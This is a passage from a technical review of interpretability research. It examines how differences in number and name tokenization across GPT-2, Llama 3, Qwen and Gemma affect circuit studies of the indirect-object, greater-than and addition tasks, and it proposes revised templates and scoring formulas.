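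The study shows that names matched on several obvious properties can still differ inside a model, and that the size of the difference depends on the model family. An IOI experiment that compares whole and split names should therefore match them at least as carefully. The study doesn't show that a split name weakens the IOI circuit, because none of its tasks is IOI.

Even if a replication uses only names that are single tokens in every model family, the families can still represent those names differently. Nayeem and Rafiei compared how models from seven open-weight families arrange the input embeddings of 7,460 names that are single tokens in all seven. Average similarity was 0.694 between models in the same family and 0.544 between models in different families, where 1 means the same arrangement.

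### Name order changes the circuit within GPT-2

Changing an IOI template to suit a new tokenizer can itself change how the circuit works, even in GPT-2 small with single-token names. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* compares the openings "When Mary and John" and "When John and Mary", both followed by a clause in which John gives Mary a bag. The study uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into more interpretable features.

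When Mary comes second, the name movers identify her name partly through a feature that marks a name after "and". This feature doesn't help when Mary comes first, because the wrong name then follows "and". GPT-2 gives the right answer in both cases but uses different information to find it.

This could matter more when names are split. If Emiko comes after "and", its first piece is the token right after it, so the feature may appear there and cause the name movers to attend to the first piece. With the names in the other order, the heads would have to rely on other features, which may be at the last piece. Averaging over both orders could then make the heads appear to attend to the whole name when they attend to one piece in each order.

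A researcher who rewrites the template for Llama should also run the new version on GPT-2. If GPT-2's circuit changes too, the new wording probably explains at least part of the difference between the families.

### A redesigned template

A redesigned experiment can keep the sentence about the store, because all its words except the names are single tokens in the five tokenizers compared earlier. The experiment varies whether the subject's name, the indirect object's name or both have two tokens. The table assumes a tokenizer that splits Monk into Mon and k and Emilee into Emi and lee. Positions don't include a BOS token.

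| Condition | Names (IO, S) | IO | S1 | S2 | END |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both whole | Mary, John | 2 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Subject split | Mary, Monk | 2 | 4–5 | 11–12 | 16 |
| Answer split | Monk, Mary | 2–3 | 5 | 11 | 15 |
| Both split | Emilee, Monk | 2–3 | 5–6 | 12–13 | 17 |

Splitting only the subject tests whether the model can detect and suppress a repeated two-token name while the answer is still a single token. Splitting only the answer tests whether the name movers can find a two-token name and output its first token, while the repeat is as easy to detect as in the original task. If splitting both names has a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects, the difficulties compound each other.

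Every model should tokenize each name in a whole-name slot as one token and each name in a split-name slot as exactly two. Within a sentence, no two names should share a token, and no token from a name should appear in the other words. The researcher should match whole and split names on length and frequency in text, since split names tend to be rarer. A set of 20 two-token names is enough to form 380 ordered pairs.

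Scoring needs an adjustment. When the subject is split, the logit difference at END compares "Mary" with "Mon", and the model may prefer one of these tokens in any sentence. Exchanging the two names normally cancels such a preference, but here it would turn the subject-split condition into the answer-split one. A better baseline is a counterfactual from the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, in which a third name replaces the second mention of the subject:

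repetition effect = LD(original prompt) − LD(prompt with third name)

The third name needs as many tokens as the subject so that both prompts have the same length. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit differences on the two prompts are 3.5 and 0.5 with whole names, and 4.0 and 2.0 with a split subject. The raw score would rise from 3.5 to 4.0, which would suggest that the model does better with the split subject. But the repetition effect, which is the difference between the two values, would fall from 3.0 to 2.0, showing that repeating the name has less influence when it is split.

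The same pair of prompts can show which piece of the repeated name the circuit uses. At each layer, the researcher runs the prompt with the third name and patches in the activation from the original prompt at the first piece of S2, then at the last piece, then at both. If patching the last piece alone restores nearly as much of the original behavior as patching both, later heads are probably reading the repeat there.

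These prompts can't show which piece of the answer the name movers read, because the two runs are identical up to the second mention of the subject. Testing this requires a corrupted prompt with a different two-token name as the indirect object. The researcher patches each piece of the original name just before the name-mover layers, after the early layers have moved information from the first piece to the last. The logit difference then compares the first pieces of the original and replacement names.

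Name pairs that share a first token, such as Emiko and Emilee, belong in a separate test because their logit difference at END is always zero. For these pairs, the researcher adds Emi to the prompt and compares the logits of ko and lee. If Emilee is the repeated name, a model that relies on simple induction should favour lee, while one that suppresses the whole repeated name should favour ko.

Replications should run all four conditions in both GPT-2 small and Llama, and analyse the two name orders separately. If splitting the subject reduces the repetition effect by a similar proportion in both models, the split explains the reduction better than the model family does. If the effect falls only in Llama, the two models probably handle split names differently. If their circuits already differ when both names are whole, split names can't explain that difference.

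## The greater-than task when years are split differently

Researchers can usually find enough names that are single tokens in several model families, but they can't do the same for years. The greater-than prompt stops after the first two digits of the end year, where Llama 3's tokenizer has no token boundary. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 have one there, but they need two more tokens to finish the year, so the original score no longer works.

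### The task and circuit in GPT-2 small

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) generated all their prompts from one template. One prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit token above 32 is a valid continuation. They drew the noun from a list of 120 nouns that can have a duration, the century from 11 to 17, and the last two digits of the start year (YY) from 02 to 98.

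Hanna and colleagues chose the years to suit GPT-2's tokenizer, which splits 1732 into 17 and 32 but encodes more frequent years, such as multiples of 100, as single tokens. GPT-2 could in principle predict 00 after 17, but that pair never appeared in training because the tokenizer always encodes "1700" as one token. They therefore removed all single-token years. They also removed the lowest and highest remaining start year in each century so that every prompt has at least one right and one wrong answer.

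Later studies of GPT-2 have kept these conditions. O'Neill and Bui (2024) apply the same filter in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*. *Beyond Components* (2025) also leaves out single-token years, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reuses the original prompts.

The main score is the probability difference, where p(y) is the probability of the two-digit token y:

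probability difference = (sum of p(y) for y > YY) − (sum of p(y) for y ≤ YY)

The score ranges from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averaged 0.817 over 10,000 prompts. O'Neill and Bui got 0.770 for the same model on 100 prompts, so two studies can differ by about 0.05 even when they test the same model. A model that always answered 99 would also score well, so Hanna and colleagues added a second measure, cutoff sharpness, which is p(YY + 1) − p(YY − 1). GPT-2 small averaged 0.060 on it.

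Hanna et al. created corrupted prompts by replacing the last two digits of the start year with 01. A component that normally favours years after 1732 then favours years after 1701, which causes errors. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a component's input only along chosen routes through the model.

The resulting circuit consists of a few attention heads in layers 5 to 9 and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11. At the final position, the heads attend to the YY token and copy its value. MLPs 9 and 10 then raise the scores of the years above YY, while MLP 11 raises the scores of roughly the next 50 years. MLP 8 works mostly through the later MLPs. When the circuit received the original prompt and the rest of the model received the 01 version, the probability difference was still 0.727, about 89% of the full model's. When the inputs were swapped, the difference fell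 to −0.366.

GPT-2's vocabulary may also make the task easier. The model's embeddings for the two-digit year tokens are already ordered by size before the first layer, except that 02 to 09 form a separate cluster. A model with a one-digit tokenizer has no token for 32, so it has to build any such order from separate digits. But it isn't clear how much GPT-2 relies on the order. When Hanna and colleagues removed the linearly readable information about YY from the heads' output, the probability difference fell only to 0.647.

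### Why the unchanged prompt fails on Llama 3

On this template, Haklay and colleagues measured 100% accuracy for GPT-2 small and 0% for Llama-3-8B. After the final 17, Llama-3-8B produced whitespace and gave the right answers a low probability. They suggest that the model has presumably never seen one two-digit token followed by another, because of how its tokenizer splits years. They ran the circuit search for this task only on GPT-2.

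An even stronger possible explanation is that a two-digit token always ends a number in Llama 3's tokenization, which groups digits in threes from the left. In Llama 3's training text, the number in "the year 17" would already be complete, so the natural continuation is a space or punctuation.

Haklay and colleagues don't report testing their explanation, for example by ending the prompt before the year. But an inability to compare numbers is an unlikely cause. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the instruction-tuned version of the same model was right 98.1% of the time when asked whether one four-digit number was greater than another.

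Two routine checks would not reveal the problem. The first is whether the prompts have equal lengths and line up token by token, which they do because Llama 3 splits every four-digit year the same way. The second is whether the script runs without an error message. Llama 3 has a token for every two-digit number, so a script written for GPT-2 still finds the probabilities of 33 to 99.

### Rewriting the score

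With a one-digit tokenizer, the prompt can still end at 17, because another digit often follows there. For the start year 1732, a next digit above 3 makes the end year valid whatever comes after it. A next digit of 3 is valid only if the digit after that is above 2:

valid = P(4) + … + P(9) + P(3) × [P(3 | 3) + … + P(9 | 3)]

invalid = P(0) + P(1) + P(2) + P(3) × [P(0 | 3) + P(1 | 3) + P(2 | 3)]

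probability difference = valid − invalid

P(4) is the probability that 4 comes directly after 17, and P(9 | 3) is the probability of 9 once the model has written 3. The calculation takes two runs, one on the prompt and one with 3 added to the end. It assumes that the model always writes a fourth digit, so a model that stopped at "174" would be counted as giving a valid year. Checking some complete answers would help show whether this happens.

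For Llama 3, the prompt has to end before the year, after "to the year" and the separate token for the space. The next token then contains the century and the decade together:

valid = P(174) + … + P(179) + P(173) × [P(3 | 173) + … + P(9 | 173)]

invalid = P(170) + P(171) + P(172) + P(173) × [P(0 | 173) + P(1 | 173) + P(2 | 173)]

century = P(170) + … + P(179)

probability difference = (valid − invalid) / century

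The division is necessary because GPT-2's prompt supplies the century, while Llama 3 can answer 1805. Dividing Llama 3's probabilities by the total for years beginning with 17 makes them conditional on that century, as GPT-2's already are. If that total is very small, the score is based on answers the model hardly ever gives, so researchers should report the total too.

The following example uses invented probabilities for the start year 1732.

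| | One-digit tokens | Three-digit tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier decade (1700–1729) | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Same decade (1730–1739) | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Later decade (1740–1799) | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0.20 |
| Last digit above 2, within the same decade | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Valid | 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.925 | 0.56 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.74 |
| Invalid | 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.075 | 0.04 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.06 |
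| Century | 1 | 0.80 |
| Probability difference | 0.85 | 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85 |

Both models distribute their answers within the century the same way, and both score 0.85. Without the division, the model with three-digit tokens would score 0.68 and look worse at the task.

Using only the first predicted token would also distort the result. In either model, the score would be 0.40 if the researcher counted the start year's decade as invalid and 0.90 if they counted it as valid. An unmodified GPT-2 script could distort the score even more. If it looked up all 100 two-digit answers in a one-digit tokenizer and kept the first token of each, it would count P(3) ten times, seven times as valid and three times as invalid. It would count every other digit's probability ten times too. The score in this example would be 7.5, when the maximum should be 1.

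Start years that end in 9 don't require the second run. No later year falls in the same decade as 1739, for example, so the first predicted token determines whether the answer is valid. Each century has nine usable start years like this, from 1709 to 1789 in the 1700s. They are convenient for a first check, but they test only whether the model can compare decades.

Cutoff sharpness can be computed the same way. For the year 1732 and a one-digit tokenizer, it is P(3) × [P(3 | 3) − P(1 | 3)].

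### How the tokens change the computation

With a one-digit tokenizer, the model also has to compute something slightly different. If the start year is 1732, GPT-2 should give a low probability to 32 after 17 and a high one to everything above it. A Qwen or Gemma model has to allow 3 as the next digit, since 1733 to 1739 are valid, so its first step is a "greater than or equal to" comparison. It needs a strict comparison only after writing 3, and none after writing a higher digit. A researcher who found MLPs in Qwen that favour the start year's decade might conclude that Qwen uses another algorithm, even though the tokenizer alone would require this.

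Corrupting 1732 to 1701 changes one token in GPT-2 but two in the other models. A one-digit tokenizer changes 3 and 2 to 0 and 1, and Llama 3's changes 173 and 2 to 170 and 1. The prompts still line up, but YY no longer has a single position. In the earliest layers, restoring only the last token of the year turns 1701 into 1702, so a patch there would show almost no effect, while restoring only the token before it gives 1731.

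Haklay and colleagues' hand-made schema divided the start year into two spans, one for the century and one for the last two digits. A schema that put all four digits in one span gave less faithful circuits when the circuits were small. The two-span schema would work for Qwen and Gemma, with two tokens in each span. It can't work for Llama 3, where a single token such as 173 contains both the century and the third digit of the year.

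In later layers, the year's last token may represent more of the number. *Date Fragments* (2025) gives a rough guide to when this happens in Qwen2.5. It uses linear probes to test whether the model's activations encode that two dates are equivalent. For dates between 1600 and 2010, the probes first reached 80% accuracy at layer 12 of 24 in the 0.5B model and at layer 4 of 28 in the 7B model, so a small Qwen model might combine the pieces of a year only about halfway through the network.

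The depth varies with the dates as well as the model. For dates between 2010 and 2025, the 7B model reached the same accuracy only at layer 17, and the 0.5B model never did. *Date Fragments* attributes this to uneven splitting of the prefix "20", but that explanation is hard to reconcile with Qwen2.5's tokenizer, which splits every number into single digits. The probes also had to process whole dates, so the results provide little evidence about the exact layer for a year alone.

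### A yes-or-no question for six models

Bhardia and colleagues avoided unfinished years by asking questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:" and comparing the logits of "Yes" and "No". They tested six models on 1,000 random prompts. Llama 3 was right 98.1% of the time, and the others 99.7% or 99.8%. For patching, they swapped the two numbers, which changes the right answer from Yes to No without changing the length of the prompt.

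They then patched each attention head's output at the last position and measured how much of the logit difference each patch restored. They also used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to see where the Yes and No prompts form separate groups. Layers and heads in the table are numbered from 0, so 17.1 is head 1 in layer 17.

| Model | Layers | Top head | Its score | Next head's score | First layer whose input separates Yes from No |
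|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7b | 28 | 17.1 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-3b | 36 | 24.5 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 25 |
| Qwen3-4b | 36 | 22.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-7b | 28 | 18.15 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 19 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 32 | 15.4 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 13 |
| Gemma2-9b-instruct | 42 | 25.8 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 18 (partly) |

In all four Qwen models, the two groups become visible right after the layer with the top head, roughly two thirds of the way through the network. In Llama 3 and Gemma 2, they appear at about 40% of the depth, well before the top head. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that a few heads create the "greater than" signal in Qwen, while in the other two families the signal emerges earlier and many components contribute to it.

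Further causal evidence comes from Qwen2.5-3b, where adding or subtracting the main direction of a top head's output shifted the balance between Yes and No almost linearly and often reversed the answer. Path patching showed that head 20.12 feeds both of the top heads, 24.5 and 24.7. The researchers didn't trace paths in Llama 3 or Gemma 2 because they found no clearly defined set of heads to start from.

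The head scores support the conclusion that the mechanism is distributed in Gemma 2, where the top two heads are almost equal and both are weak, but not in Llama 3. Llama 3's top head scores 2.6 times as high as the next one, a larger lead than in any of the Qwen models. The case for a distributed mechanism in Llama 3 therefore depends mainly on the early separation. PCA is a limited test of that because it shows only the strongest directions of variation, so a weaker signal could be present earlier in Qwen without being visible. A trained linear probe at each layer would be more sensitive.

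### One digit or three at the same position

Bhardia and colleagues report that patching the first digit of each number has a measurable effect in every model. They give the positions as 3 and 9 for Qwen2.5-7b and Gemma 2, but 3 and 7 for Llama 3. The tokenizers explain the difference if position 0 holds a BOS token:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
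| Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 | (BOS) | Is | ▁ | 1 | 9 | 2 | 3 | ▁> | ▁ | 1 |
| Llama 3 | (BOS) | Is | ▁ | 192 | 3 | ▁> | ▁ | 198 | 7 | ? |

What Bhardia and colleagues call the first digit is therefore probably a three-digit token in Llama 3. They don't discuss this, so it is an inference from the position numbers. It fits both of Llama 3's positions exactly, but the same count doesn't fit eight-digit numbers in Qwen2.5-3b, where it puts the second number at position 13 and they put it at 11.

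If the inference is right, the questions were not equally hard for all the models. Two random four-digit numbers share their first digit one time in 9, but share their first three digits only one time in 900. Llama 3 can therefore answer almost every question by comparing the first token of each number, while Qwen and Gemma need later digits in about 11% of cases. A patch at position 3 also replaces three digits in Llama 3 but only one in the others.

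This could help explain why the signal appears early in Llama 3, but it can't explain why Gemma 2 differs from Qwen, since both split numbers into single digits and their tokens for this prompt line up exactly. Unless Llama 3 and Gemma 2 have early signals for unrelated reasons, the cause must be something other than digit splitting.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer questions and follow requests, is one possible cause, since Llama 3 and Gemma 2 are the only models in the study with "instruct" in their names. But the names may be misleading, because Alibaba publishes its instruction-tuned Qwen3 models under the plain name and adds "Base" to the others. If Bhardia and colleagues used the plain versions, two of the Qwen models were also instruction-tuned and still had the later signal. Size is a less likely cause, since Qwen2.5-7b is nearly as large as Llama 3 but resembles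 the smaller Qwen models.

### Where Qwen makes the comparison

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a prompt ending "The maximum of y1 and y2 is", which the model must complete with the larger number. They used 2,000 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers and kept only pairs with different first digits, about 90% of all pairs, so that the first digit of the answer shows which number the model chose.

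In the model studied, attention head 14.14 copies the first number to the position of the second. MLP neurons in layer 14 then compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in layer 15 combine these partial results into an overall comparison. This resembles GPT-2 small, where attention heads pass the start year to MLPs, which do the comparison. The same split between attention heads and MLPs may therefore persist when both the tokenizer and the prompt change.

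The models differ more in their individual neurons. In GPT-2's MLP 10, no single neuron computes greater-than, but the ten most important ones together approximate it. In Qwen, some layer-15 neurons nearly compute it alone. The form of the answer could explain this difference. GPT-2 has to favour a different set of year tokens for each start year, and one neuron can only strengthen or weaken a fixed pattern of tokens. Qwen only has to identify which of two positions holds the larger number, which a single neuron can represent.

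The result also raises the question of whether the heads in the yes-or-no study create the comparison signal. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the comparison is complete by layer 15 at the second number's position. The top head that Bhardia and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7b is in layer 18 and acts at the last position. They argue that such heads create the signal, because PCA shows no separation in the residual stream just before them. But if they applied PCA at the last position, as their patching of the heads suggests, the head could be copying a finished result from the second number's position.

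Qwen would then differ from the other families in when the result reaches the end of the prompt, not in when or how the model computes it. This is only a possibility, because the two studies differ in model version and wording. Repeating the PCA at the second number's position in all six models would test it.

### What each format can compare

The yes-or-no format makes families easier to compare because the answer is one token in every model, so the same logit difference works for all of them. It also removes the influence of how long wars and pilgrimages usually last, an influence that may explain why GPT-2's probabilities fall again 15 to 20 years after the start year. Bhardia and colleagues chose the format to study a true-or-false computation and avoid behaviour resembling induction.

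Asking the model to compare two complete numbers changes the task, since the original required it to produce one. The model also has to express the comparison as a word, which may involve components with no equivalent in the year task. In the year task, GPT-2's MLPs directly raise the scores of later years, which the new task doesn't require.

As in the indirect-object task, a new wording can change GPT-2's circuit. Hanna and colleagues' circuit recovered 98.8% of GPT-2's performance on "The [noun] started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17", but only 67.8% on a list of increasing years, "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17". Adding MLP 7 and two more heads raised the second figure to 90.3%.

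The six-model study also has no GPT-2 baseline. Its smallest model has 1.7 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT-2 small. GPT-2 small might not be able to answer the question, since it always repeated YY when Hanna and colleagues gave it "17YY is smaller than 17". Adding GPT-2 to the comparison would also introduce a third kind of input, because it encodes 1923 and 1987 as one token each. The study can show differences between Qwen, Llama and Gemma, but not whether any of them has the GPT-2 circuit.

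The maximum prompt is a possible compromise. If both numbers have two digits and their first digits differ, the first number token in the answer identifies the model's choice in every family, whether that token is one digit (Qwen and Gemma) or the whole number (GPT-2 and Llama 3). If the space before a number is a separate token, the prompt has to include it.

The year template with the rewritten score stays closest to the original experiment. A replication could use the same nouns and start years in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3, with the years limited to those GPT-2 splits into two tokens. The other three tokenizers split all four-digit years consistently, so the years need no further filtering.

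## Arithmetic circuits under one-digit and three-digit tokens

When a model compares two years, it can stop at the first digit that differs. Addition is harder, because the rightmost digit can change every digit to its left. People avoid this by starting from the right, but a language model writes from the left, and its tokenizer determines how many digits of the answer it has to write at once.

### One sum with both kinds of token

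In 47 + 85 = 132, the answer is a single token in Llama 3, so the model must predict all three digits at once. The units add to 7 + 5 = 12, which gives 2 and carries 1. The tens add to 4 + 8 + 1 = 13, which gives 3 and carries 1 as the hundreds digit. The model may not follow these steps, but to answer correctly it has to score 132 higher than 122, the result without the first carry.

Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral 7B write the same answer in three predictions:

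| Prediction | What the model needs | Digit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 + 8 is more than 9, so the answer starts with a carried 1 | 1 |
| Second | 4 + 8 = 12, plus the carry from 7 + 5, makes 13 | 3 |
| Third | 7 + 5 = 12, of which only the 2 remains | 2 |

The first digit is a carry from a column that the model hasn't written yet. The units don't affect it here, because 4 + 8 already exceeds 9. But in 47 + 52 = 99 and 47 + 55 = 102, the tens digits add up to 9, so the units determine whether the answer starts with 9 or 1.

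The number of digits per token changes what a standard measurement, the logit difference, can detect. In Llama 3, the logit difference between 132 and 122 at the end of the prompt shows whether the model has carried the 1. In Gemma 2, both answers start with the same token, so the difference there is always zero, and the carry affects the prediction one position later.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modular Arithmetic* that the key difference is in the output rather than the input. A model with three-digit tokens must produce the full answer at once, while a model with one-digit tokens can produce the first digit and leave the rest to later predictions. They conclude that the two kinds of model learn fundamentally different tasks.

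### Circuits found with whole-number tokens

The first detailed circuit studies used numbers that are single tokens. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, worked mainly with GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokenizer. They kept operands and answers between 1 and 300 because larger numbers split into several tokens.

They patched the output of each attention block and MLP between questions with different operands. Three kinds of component had large effects: the first MLP at the operands, attention in layers 11 to 18 at the last position, and the MLPs around layer 20 at the last position. When they patched between questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, the late MLPs had much less effect, while attention had about as much as before. This suggests that attention brings the operands to the last position and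 the MLPs there produce the result.

Stolfo and colleagues also tested Pythia 2.8B and LLaMA 7B. The limit of 300 doesn't ensure that each number is a single token in LLaMA 7B, whose tokenizer splits numbers into individual digits. Applied literally, the rule that operands and answers must be in the vocabulary would allow only the numbers 0 to 9 for that model.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined the late MLPs neuron by neuron in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Again, every operand and answer was a single token. They patched from a prompt with another answer and used the same measure as Stolfo and colleagues:

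effect = ½ × [(P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r)]

Here r is the right answer, r′ is the answer to the other prompt, and P and P\* are the probabilities before and after the patch. The measure requires r and r′ to be different tokens. If a researcher scored only first digits, 132 and 145 would both be scored as 1, and any change in that digit's probability, up or down, would give a positive effect.

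In Llama 3 8B, a probe could read the answer accurately only at the last position and only from layer 16 of 32. The circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance, and about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) in the middle and late MLPs were enough to compute the answers correctly. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For example, one is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, so for 226 − 68 it raises the scores of 158 and the other tokens in that range. Neurons with other patterns narrow the choice. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the top neurons to such patterns and call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

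A neuron of this kind couldn't work the same way in Gemma 2, which has no single tokens for the numbers from 150 to 180. It could raise the score of 1 as the first digit, but a neuron for results between 100 and 199 would do that just as well. A search for the same neurons in a model with one-digit tokens might therefore find fewer range patterns, even if that model also relied on heuristics.

*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) also uses a one-token design, with operands from 1 to 999 and sums from 200 to 999. The prompt ends with a space, and the model's next token counts as its answer. Llama-3-8B answers correctly about 99% of the time. The same script would mark every answer from a model with one-digit tokens as wrong, however well the model could add, because the script would compare a single digit with a three-digit sum.

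### Separate digits inside a single token

Models seem to recover a number's digits even when the number is a single token, which doesn't specify them. Levy and Geva (2024) trained probes on Llama 3 and Mistral. According to a summary by Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, the probes could read each decimal digit but could not directly read the number's exact value. The result is more surprising for Llama 3, because Mistral receives each digit as a separate token.

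Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues asked whether models also calculate digit by digit. They looked for MLP neurons whose activation depends on the digits in one column, such as 7 + 1 in the units, and patched only those neurons. When they patched the units neurons' activations from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578, the answer became 573.

The table shows how often a patch produced exactly the intended change on 200 pairs of addition problems. All three models have tokens for whole three-digit numbers.

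| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These results come from the best of seven cut-offs for selecting neurons, so they are somewhat favourable. Even so, the patches mostly changed either the intended digit or nothing, which supports the idea of separate groups. But in Llama 3 8B, an average of 60.3% of a layer's MLP neurons belonged to one of these groups, far more than the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. One reason may be that they chose neurons by their effect on the answer, whereas these groups were chosen by what the neurons respond to.

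None of those problems involved a carry. In a test on Llama 3 8B that did, Baeumel and colleagues patched the units group from 347 + 415 = 762, where the units carry, into 347 + 231 = 578. The answer shifted mainly towards 572 rather than 582. The patch changed the units digit without transferring the carry, so the model probably handles carries elsewhere.

Baeumel and colleagues also searched Gemma 2 9B, which tokenizes numbers one digit at a time, at the position that produces the first digit. The hundreds group included 70 to 90% of each layer's MLP neurons. The tens group was large in layers 28 to 31 and then shrank drastically, and there was no units group. They count this as evidence that digit circuits exist under both one-digit and three-digit tokenization. It is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a position that produces only the hundreds digit could hardly show three groups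 working in parallel. Repeating the search at the next two positions, where Gemma produces the tens and units digits, would be a fairer comparison.

The operands also reach the last position later in Gemma 2 9B, at layer 28 of 42, compared with layers 15 and 16 of 32 in Llama 3 8B. Gemma has to combine the digits of each operand first, but that alone is unlikely to explain the delay, because Busigin and Pinter found that the smaller Gemma 2 2B assembles three-token words by layer 4.

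Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe another mechanism in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using operands that are single tokens in all three. They propose that these models represent numbers on a helix, which combines several circles with a straight line for overall size. Adding two numbers then resembles turning the hand of a clock. On a circle with ten steps, 47 is at 7, and adding 85 moves the hand 5 steps further to 2, the units digit of the sum. On a circle with a hundred steps, the same sum ends at 32.

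This account may extend beyond written sums. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues in which Llama-3.1-8B uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for questions such as which month is six months after August. But Llama 3.1 also has three-digit tokens. A model with one-digit tokens has no single vector for 47 until it has combined the 4 and the 7, so a researcher looking for the helix would first have to find where that happens.

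### How far ahead models look for a carry

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, compared Llama-3-8B with Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which both use one-digit tokens. They gave the models sums of two three-digit numbers and trained probes to read each digit of the answer as the model starts writing the answer. In Llama 3, the probes read all three digits. In the other two models, they read the first digit well and the second less well, and their accuracy on the last digit stayed below 24%, compared with about 10% by chance.

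They propose that models look only one column ahead. If the digits in the next column add up to t, the carry from it is one of two values:

carry = ⌊t / 10⌋ or ⌊(t + 1) / 10⌋

The brackets mean rounding down, and the added 1 stands for a possible carry from the next column to the right. For the first digit of 147 + 293, t is 4 + 9 = 13 and both values are 1, so the digit must be 4. For 147 + 255, t is 9 and the values are 0 and 1, so the model can't determine from t whether the answer starts with 3 or 4.

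Gemma and Mistral did make most of their first-digit mistakes on problems of the second kind. Baeumel and colleagues also calculate that a model following this rule would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the 94.6% to 98.0% they measured. However, the calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. A sum of 9 is the most common, occurring in 10 of the 100 digit pairs, so the prediction should be about 95%. Three of the four measured accuracies are above that. The models may therefore have some information about the units digit in the difficult cases, which would also fit the probes' accuracy being slightly above chance.

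Llama 3 avoids this problem with answers of up to 999 because it predicts each as a single token. Baeumel and colleagues also tested it on six-digit numbers, which it splits into two three-digit tokens. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, the 3 in 223 depends on a carry that starts two columns to its right. Accuracy for that digit dropped sharply on such sums, but not when the carry started in the column immediately to the right. Llama 3 thus seems to have the same one-column limit, but the limit affects its answers only at a token boundary.

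Three-digit tokens can also misalign the digits of numbers with different lengths. In 1732 + 468 = 2200, tokenizers that group from the left produce 173 and 2, then 468, then 220 and 0, so digits with the same place value fall at different positions within their tokens. Singh and Strouse found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 added better when commas forced grouping from the right, as in 1,732. They attribute the improvement to better alignment between the addends and the answer, and report that the difference was smaller in larger models. The six-digit test avoids this problem because both operands and the answer have the same length.

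### Findings tested under both digit rules

The following table lists the models in which researchers have tested each finding.

| Finding | Whole-number tokens | One-digit tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention brings the operands to the last position, and MLPs there compute the result | GPT-J, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 | LLaMA 7B, Gemma 2 9B |
| Probes can read separate decimal digits | Llama 3 | Mistral |
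| Models look one column ahead for a carry | Llama 3 | Gemma 7B, Mistral |
| Each digit of the answer has its own group of neurons | Llama 3, OLMo 2 | Gemma 2 9B, first digit only |
| Neurons respond to simple patterns in the operands or the result | GPT-J, Pythia, Llama 3 | None of these studies |
| Models add by turning circles on a helix | GPT-J, Pythia, Llama 3.1 | None of these studies |

More general findings have better support under both tokenization rules. The two most specific accounts of how models add, heuristic neurons and the helix, come from models that predict the whole answer at once. Gemma and Qwen predict it one digit at a time, and if a study failed to find either mechanism in them, this difference in task would be enough to explain the result.

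### MIB's arithmetic scores

*MIB*, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, includes about 75,000 addition and subtraction problems with operands of up to two digits. Each pair of operands appears in six wordings, from "27+64=" to "The sum of 27 and 64 is:". All subtraction problems have positive answers.

| Model | Digits per token | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Up to three | 0.95 | 0.89 |
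| Gemma 2 2B | One | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | One | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| GPT-2 small | By frequency | 0.00 | 0.09 |

For Llama and GPT-2, the answer is a single token. For Gemma and Qwen, Mueller and colleagues let the model generate as many tokens as the correct answer has digits, then require an exact match. This is slightly lenient because generation stops at the correct length. If the answer is 91 and the model would have written 912, the output is cut off at 91 and counted as correct. In Llama 3, 912 is a different token from 91 and would count as wrong.

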